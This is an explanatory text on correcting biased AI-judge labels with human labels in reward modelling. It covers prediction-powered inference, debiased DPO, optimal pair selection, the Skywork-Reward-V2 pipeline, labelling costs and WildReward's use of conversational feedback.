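
### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer answers with bullet points to answers in plain prose. A judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the bulleted answer 62 per cent of the time. People and the judge then both label another 400 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. On these, people pick the bulleted answer 55 per cent of the time and the judge picks it 61 per cent of the time. The judge overstates the preference by six points, so the corrected estimate is

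$$0.62 - (0.61 - 0.55) = 0.56.$$

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. It removes the judge's bias on average, however large the bias is, as long as the 400 pairs are a random sample.

The measurement of the bias is itself uncertain, though. If people and the judge disagree on 22 per cent of the 400 pairs, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

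$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.22 - 0.06^2}{400}} = 0.024.$$

The 400 human labels alone give an estimate of 55 per cent with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the 10,000 AI labels add almost nothing.

The developer can do better by applying only part of the adjustment:

$$0.55 + \lambda\,(0.62 - 0.61).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ applies the full correction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the judge's labels. The best value here is about 0.54, which lowers the standard error to 0.021. The 400 human labels then give the same precision as about 570 would without a judge. More AI labels would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would raise the 570 only to about 580. A better judge would help much more. If it disagreed with people on 10 per cent of pairs instead of 22, with the same averages, the 400 human labels would be equivalent to about 1,050.

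*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a general limit for the related problem of using a judge to measure a model's accuracy. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the example, the number falls by 30 per cent, from 570 to 400.

### Correcting the training loss

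A reward has to capture many such preferences at once. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, therefore apply the correction to the training loss. Their first method, debiased DPO or DDPO, trains a policy directly on the pairs. Write $\hat z_i$ for the judge's label on pair $i$, $z_i$ for the human label, and $\ell_i$ for the ordinary DPO loss. With $N$ AI-labelled pairs and $n$ pairs labelled by both, the corrected loss is

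$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI}} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big].$$

The bracket is zero where the judge and the person agree. Where they disagree, the formula removes the loss for the judge's choice and adds the loss for the person's. In the example above, the entire correction would come from 88 disputed pairs, each counting 25 times as much as an ordinary AI label. The ordinary loss can't fall below zero, but this one can keep falling as training pushes the scores in those 88 pairs further apart. The theoretical guarantees rule this out by assuming that rewards are bounded and the policy isn't too flexible.

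The weights $w_i$ matter when different models wrote the two sets of pairs. Each weight compares how probable a pair's answers are under the two models, so that human-labelled pairs count for more when they resemble the AI-labelled ones. The weights can become very large. If a pair's two answers have 100 tokens each, and every token is 5 per cent more probable under the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs than under the other, the weight is about 17,000. The method is therefore easiest to use when the same model wrote both sets, because every weight is then 1.

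A second method, DIPO, estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's, without relying on the Bradley–Terry model. In theory, its estimate can reach the lowest possible variance. But that result requires the judge's probabilities to converge to people's, so it doesn't cover a judge with a lasting bias.

Xia and colleagues tested DDPO on two datasets of human comparisons. They flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random to imitate a poor judge, then restored the original labels on a fifth of the pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each policy's answers to reference answers from the dataset.

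| Labels used to train the policy | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| Mixed, without correction | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| Mixed, with DDPO | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| All human | 80.4% | 68.0% |

DDPO nearly matches the policy trained on all the human labels, but the study doesn't include a policy trained only on the fifth of the data with human labels. That comparison matters because labels flipped at random 40 per cent of the time contain very little information. If people were evenly split in the bullet-point example, the full correction with such a judge would have a standard error of 0.032, larger than the 0.025 from the human labels alone. Random flips also differ from the systematic errors that the method is meant to correct.

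Two further tests used a stronger language model in place of people and another model as the judge. In one, the two sets of labels agreed on 62 per cent of pairs, and DDPO raised the win rate from 72.3 to 79.1 per cent, compared with 83.7 when the stronger model labelled everything. In the other, they agreed on 78 per cent of pairs, as in the example above, and DIPO's full correction raised the win rate on summaries only from 77.6 to 79.0 per cent. A version that gave the stronger model's labels extra weight, by adding an estimate from those labels alone to the corrected estimate, reached 82.4 per cent, close to the 84.3 achieved when that model labelled everything. This weighting corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, so the gain fits the example, although adding the estimates may also have weakened the penalty for drifting. No people rated any of these policies.

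### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer with a fixed budget can also choose pairs that make the judge's bias easier to detect. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, assume that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the judge adds a bias:

$$\text{people's log-odds} = \theta^{\mathsf T}x, \qquad \text{judge's log-odds} = \theta^{\mathsf T}x + a^{\mathsf T}w.$$

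Here $x$ describes how the two answers differ in features that people may value, and $w$ describes how they differ in features that sway the judge. The method estimates $\theta$, what people value, and $a$, the bias, together. The information left for estimating $\theta$ is

$$I = A - C D^{-1} C^{\mathsf T},$$

where $A$ is the information about $\theta$ if the bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap.

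Suppose the judge's only bias is towards longer answers. It labels 100 pairs that all have the same difference in quality, and every label is equally informative.

| The better answer is | $A$ | $C$ | $D$ | Information left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always longer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Longer in half the pairs, equally long in the rest | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Longer in half the pairs, shorter in the rest | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

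If the better answer is always longer, the labels can't show whether the judge is responding to quality or length. Balancing the pairs for length removes this problem without changing the judge. A judge that passes a check on random pairs can still mislead, because its length bias may cancel out in the random sample and then reappear when the developer selects pairs in which the better answer is usually longer.

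The selection method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, looks for the most informative pairs, giving priority to features that would change the policy's answers. Du and colleagues tested it on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges, using budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. In the table, policy error is the distance from a policy based on a larger set of human preferences, and accuracy is for predicting people's choices on new pairs.

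| New labels | Policy error (thousandths) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human and judge labels, random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| The same, pairs chosen without allowing for bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| The same, pairs chosen by the new method | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Allowing for bias reduced the policy error by 29 per cent but raised accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. The practical benefit is uncertain because the policy error is measured against a fitted model and nobody rated new answers. Used without the judge, a few hundred new human labels made the fitted reward worse than it was at the start, probably because they were too few to estimate it reliably on their own.

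The method also used 8,575 earlier pairs, labelled by both people and judges, to learn which features sway each judge. These pairs don't count towards the budgets. In a simulation, the method did worse than the one that ignores bias when there was too little historical data, but did better when there were about twice as many historical examples as new judge labels. It is therefore most useful to a developer who already has many human comparisons and wants to add to them cheaply.

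### Human checking in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes human and AI labelling on a much larger scale. The team at Skywork AI collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public datasets. People verified a "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set, given similar examples from the gold one. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and used its errors to choose which pairs to label next. They searched for eight similar new pairs for each gold pair the model got wrong, but only one for a pair it got right with 90 per cent confidence. After eight rounds, they used two reward models, one trained only on human-verified pairs, to filter and relabel the remaining data without further human work. They kept 26 million pairs.

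To find out what people contributed, the team compared several ways of labelling data in the first round. Language models alone raised the average score on reward-model benchmarks by only 0.1 points. Showing them similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9. In a separate experiment, the gain from human labels depended on how much help the annotators had:

| Labels added to the starting data | Average score |
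|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the answers | 71.4 |
| People who also saw criteria written by a language model | 72.1 |
| People who could also use search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Unaided people added little more than unaided language models did. Most of the improvement came from people with tools, so it is hard to attribute it to the people or the AI alone. Each group of labels also covered different pairs, and the team had found that the choice of pairs could account for up to 0.6 points, more than the gain from unaided people.

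The difference grew over repeated rounds. With human guidance, the score reached 79.0 after eight rounds, compared with 74.2 when only language models and a reward model filtered the data. The team also reversed the labels on rejected pairs and added them back. This raised the score to 83.0 with human guidance, but only to 74.5 without it. Human judgements evidently helped identify mislabelled pairs as well as pairs worth keeping.

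Another test compared labels with the gold set. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, labels from language models alone matched the gold set 75 per cent of the time, those from people without AI tools 81 per cent, and those from language models guided by human examples 93 per cent. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63, 76 and 84 per cent. But people had used language models to make the gold set, so the test may favour methods that combine the two, and it doesn't show that guided models judge better than unaided people.

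The finished reward models predict human votes well. The 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 agreed with 77.3 per cent of the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE, compared with 75.7 per cent for the combined votes of all the language models used for labelling. It scored about seven points higher than the Qwen-based version mentioned earlier. It also beat the automatic rubrics of Shen and colleagues, which had done better than the Qwen-based version on a similar set of votes.

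The human labels cover some kinds of preference much better than others. The team gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide. Annotators also followed set criteria instead of choosing the answer they liked, which the team acknowledge may miss minority preferences. The results are strong evidence that checked labels improve a reward model's accuracy, but weaker evidence about taste or values. The team also lacked the resources to run the newest reasoning models on all the data, and a stronger judge might need less human help.

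### What the labels cost

The Skywork team estimate that each human-checked pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes. The cost is well below Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more, perhaps because some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That would total roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a per cent of the final 26 million.

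AI labels also cost more when a developer tries to make them reliable. The Skywork team asked several models to judge each pair repeatedly and showed them human examples. For planning, they assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided AI label and $0.01 for a pair that passes through the automatic filter. A guided label then costs a tenth as much as a human one, whereas Lambert's figures suggest a hundredth or less. At the team's prices, $50,000 buys either 100,000 human labels or 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided AI labels.

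These prices affect whether correcting a judge is worthwhile. In the bullet-point example, the judge's labels were as useful as about 170 extra human labels. By Lambert's estimates, those human labels would cost at least $170 and the judge's 10,400 labels less than $104. By the Skywork team's estimates, the human labels would cost $85 and guided AI labels $520, so it would be cheaper to ask people. If the developer can use the same AI labels to estimate many different preferences, their cost is spread across those estimates.

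The Skywork team suggest that on the order of 100,000 carefully chosen human labels are enough to guide the rest of the process. Christian and colleagues needed about as many preference pairs to reduce the base model's influence. Commercial developers' use of human labels is harder to assess because, as Lambert notes, the balance of human and AI data in their newest models is unknown.

### Feedback from ordinary conversations

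Human feedback can also come from ordinary chatbot use. A user who replies "that's the wrong year" has pointed out an error without being asked to compare responses. *WildReward* trained a reward model on such replies from WildChat conversations.

Most replies contain no clear feedback. In a sample of 10,000, about 82 per cent were neutral, 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to sort replies into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and counted a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive. Discarding the neutral level left 186,000 rated answers. Using a language model to convert human replies into ratings loses much of their detail. For example, "that's the wrong year" and "you forgot my second question" can both receive the same rating for an error.

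The reward model learns the probability that an answer's rating $y$ exceeds each of the three lower levels. Its score is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8 out of 4. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it estimates how satisfied a user would be, so a developer can compare it across prompts.

Users' reactions can be a poor guide to safety, because people often complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b look for such complaints, and it corrected 572 of them, about 0.3 per cent of the data. When requests were harmful, these corrections raised the smaller reward model's preference for a proper refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. However, when requests were harmless, they lowered its preference for a helpful answer over a refusal from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent.

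Reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many people consistently did better, even when the amount of data stayed the same. This suggests that a few annotators can't fully replace a varied group.

The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with 62.5 per cent of the human votes in PPE, within the range of eight older reward models trained on preference pairs. The researchers also used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with newly written answers at each step. Its average score on six automatic tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with ArmoRM, one of the older reward models. These comparisons involve different base models, so they don't isolate the value of the conversations.

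Skywork's Qwen-based reward model is a closer comparison because it also started from Qwen3-8B. It matched 70.6 per cent of the same votes and scored 93.7 on RewardBench, against 86.0 for the model trained on conversations. But Skywork's model was trained on about 140 times as many examples, so the gap may be due as much to the amount of data as to the type of feedback.
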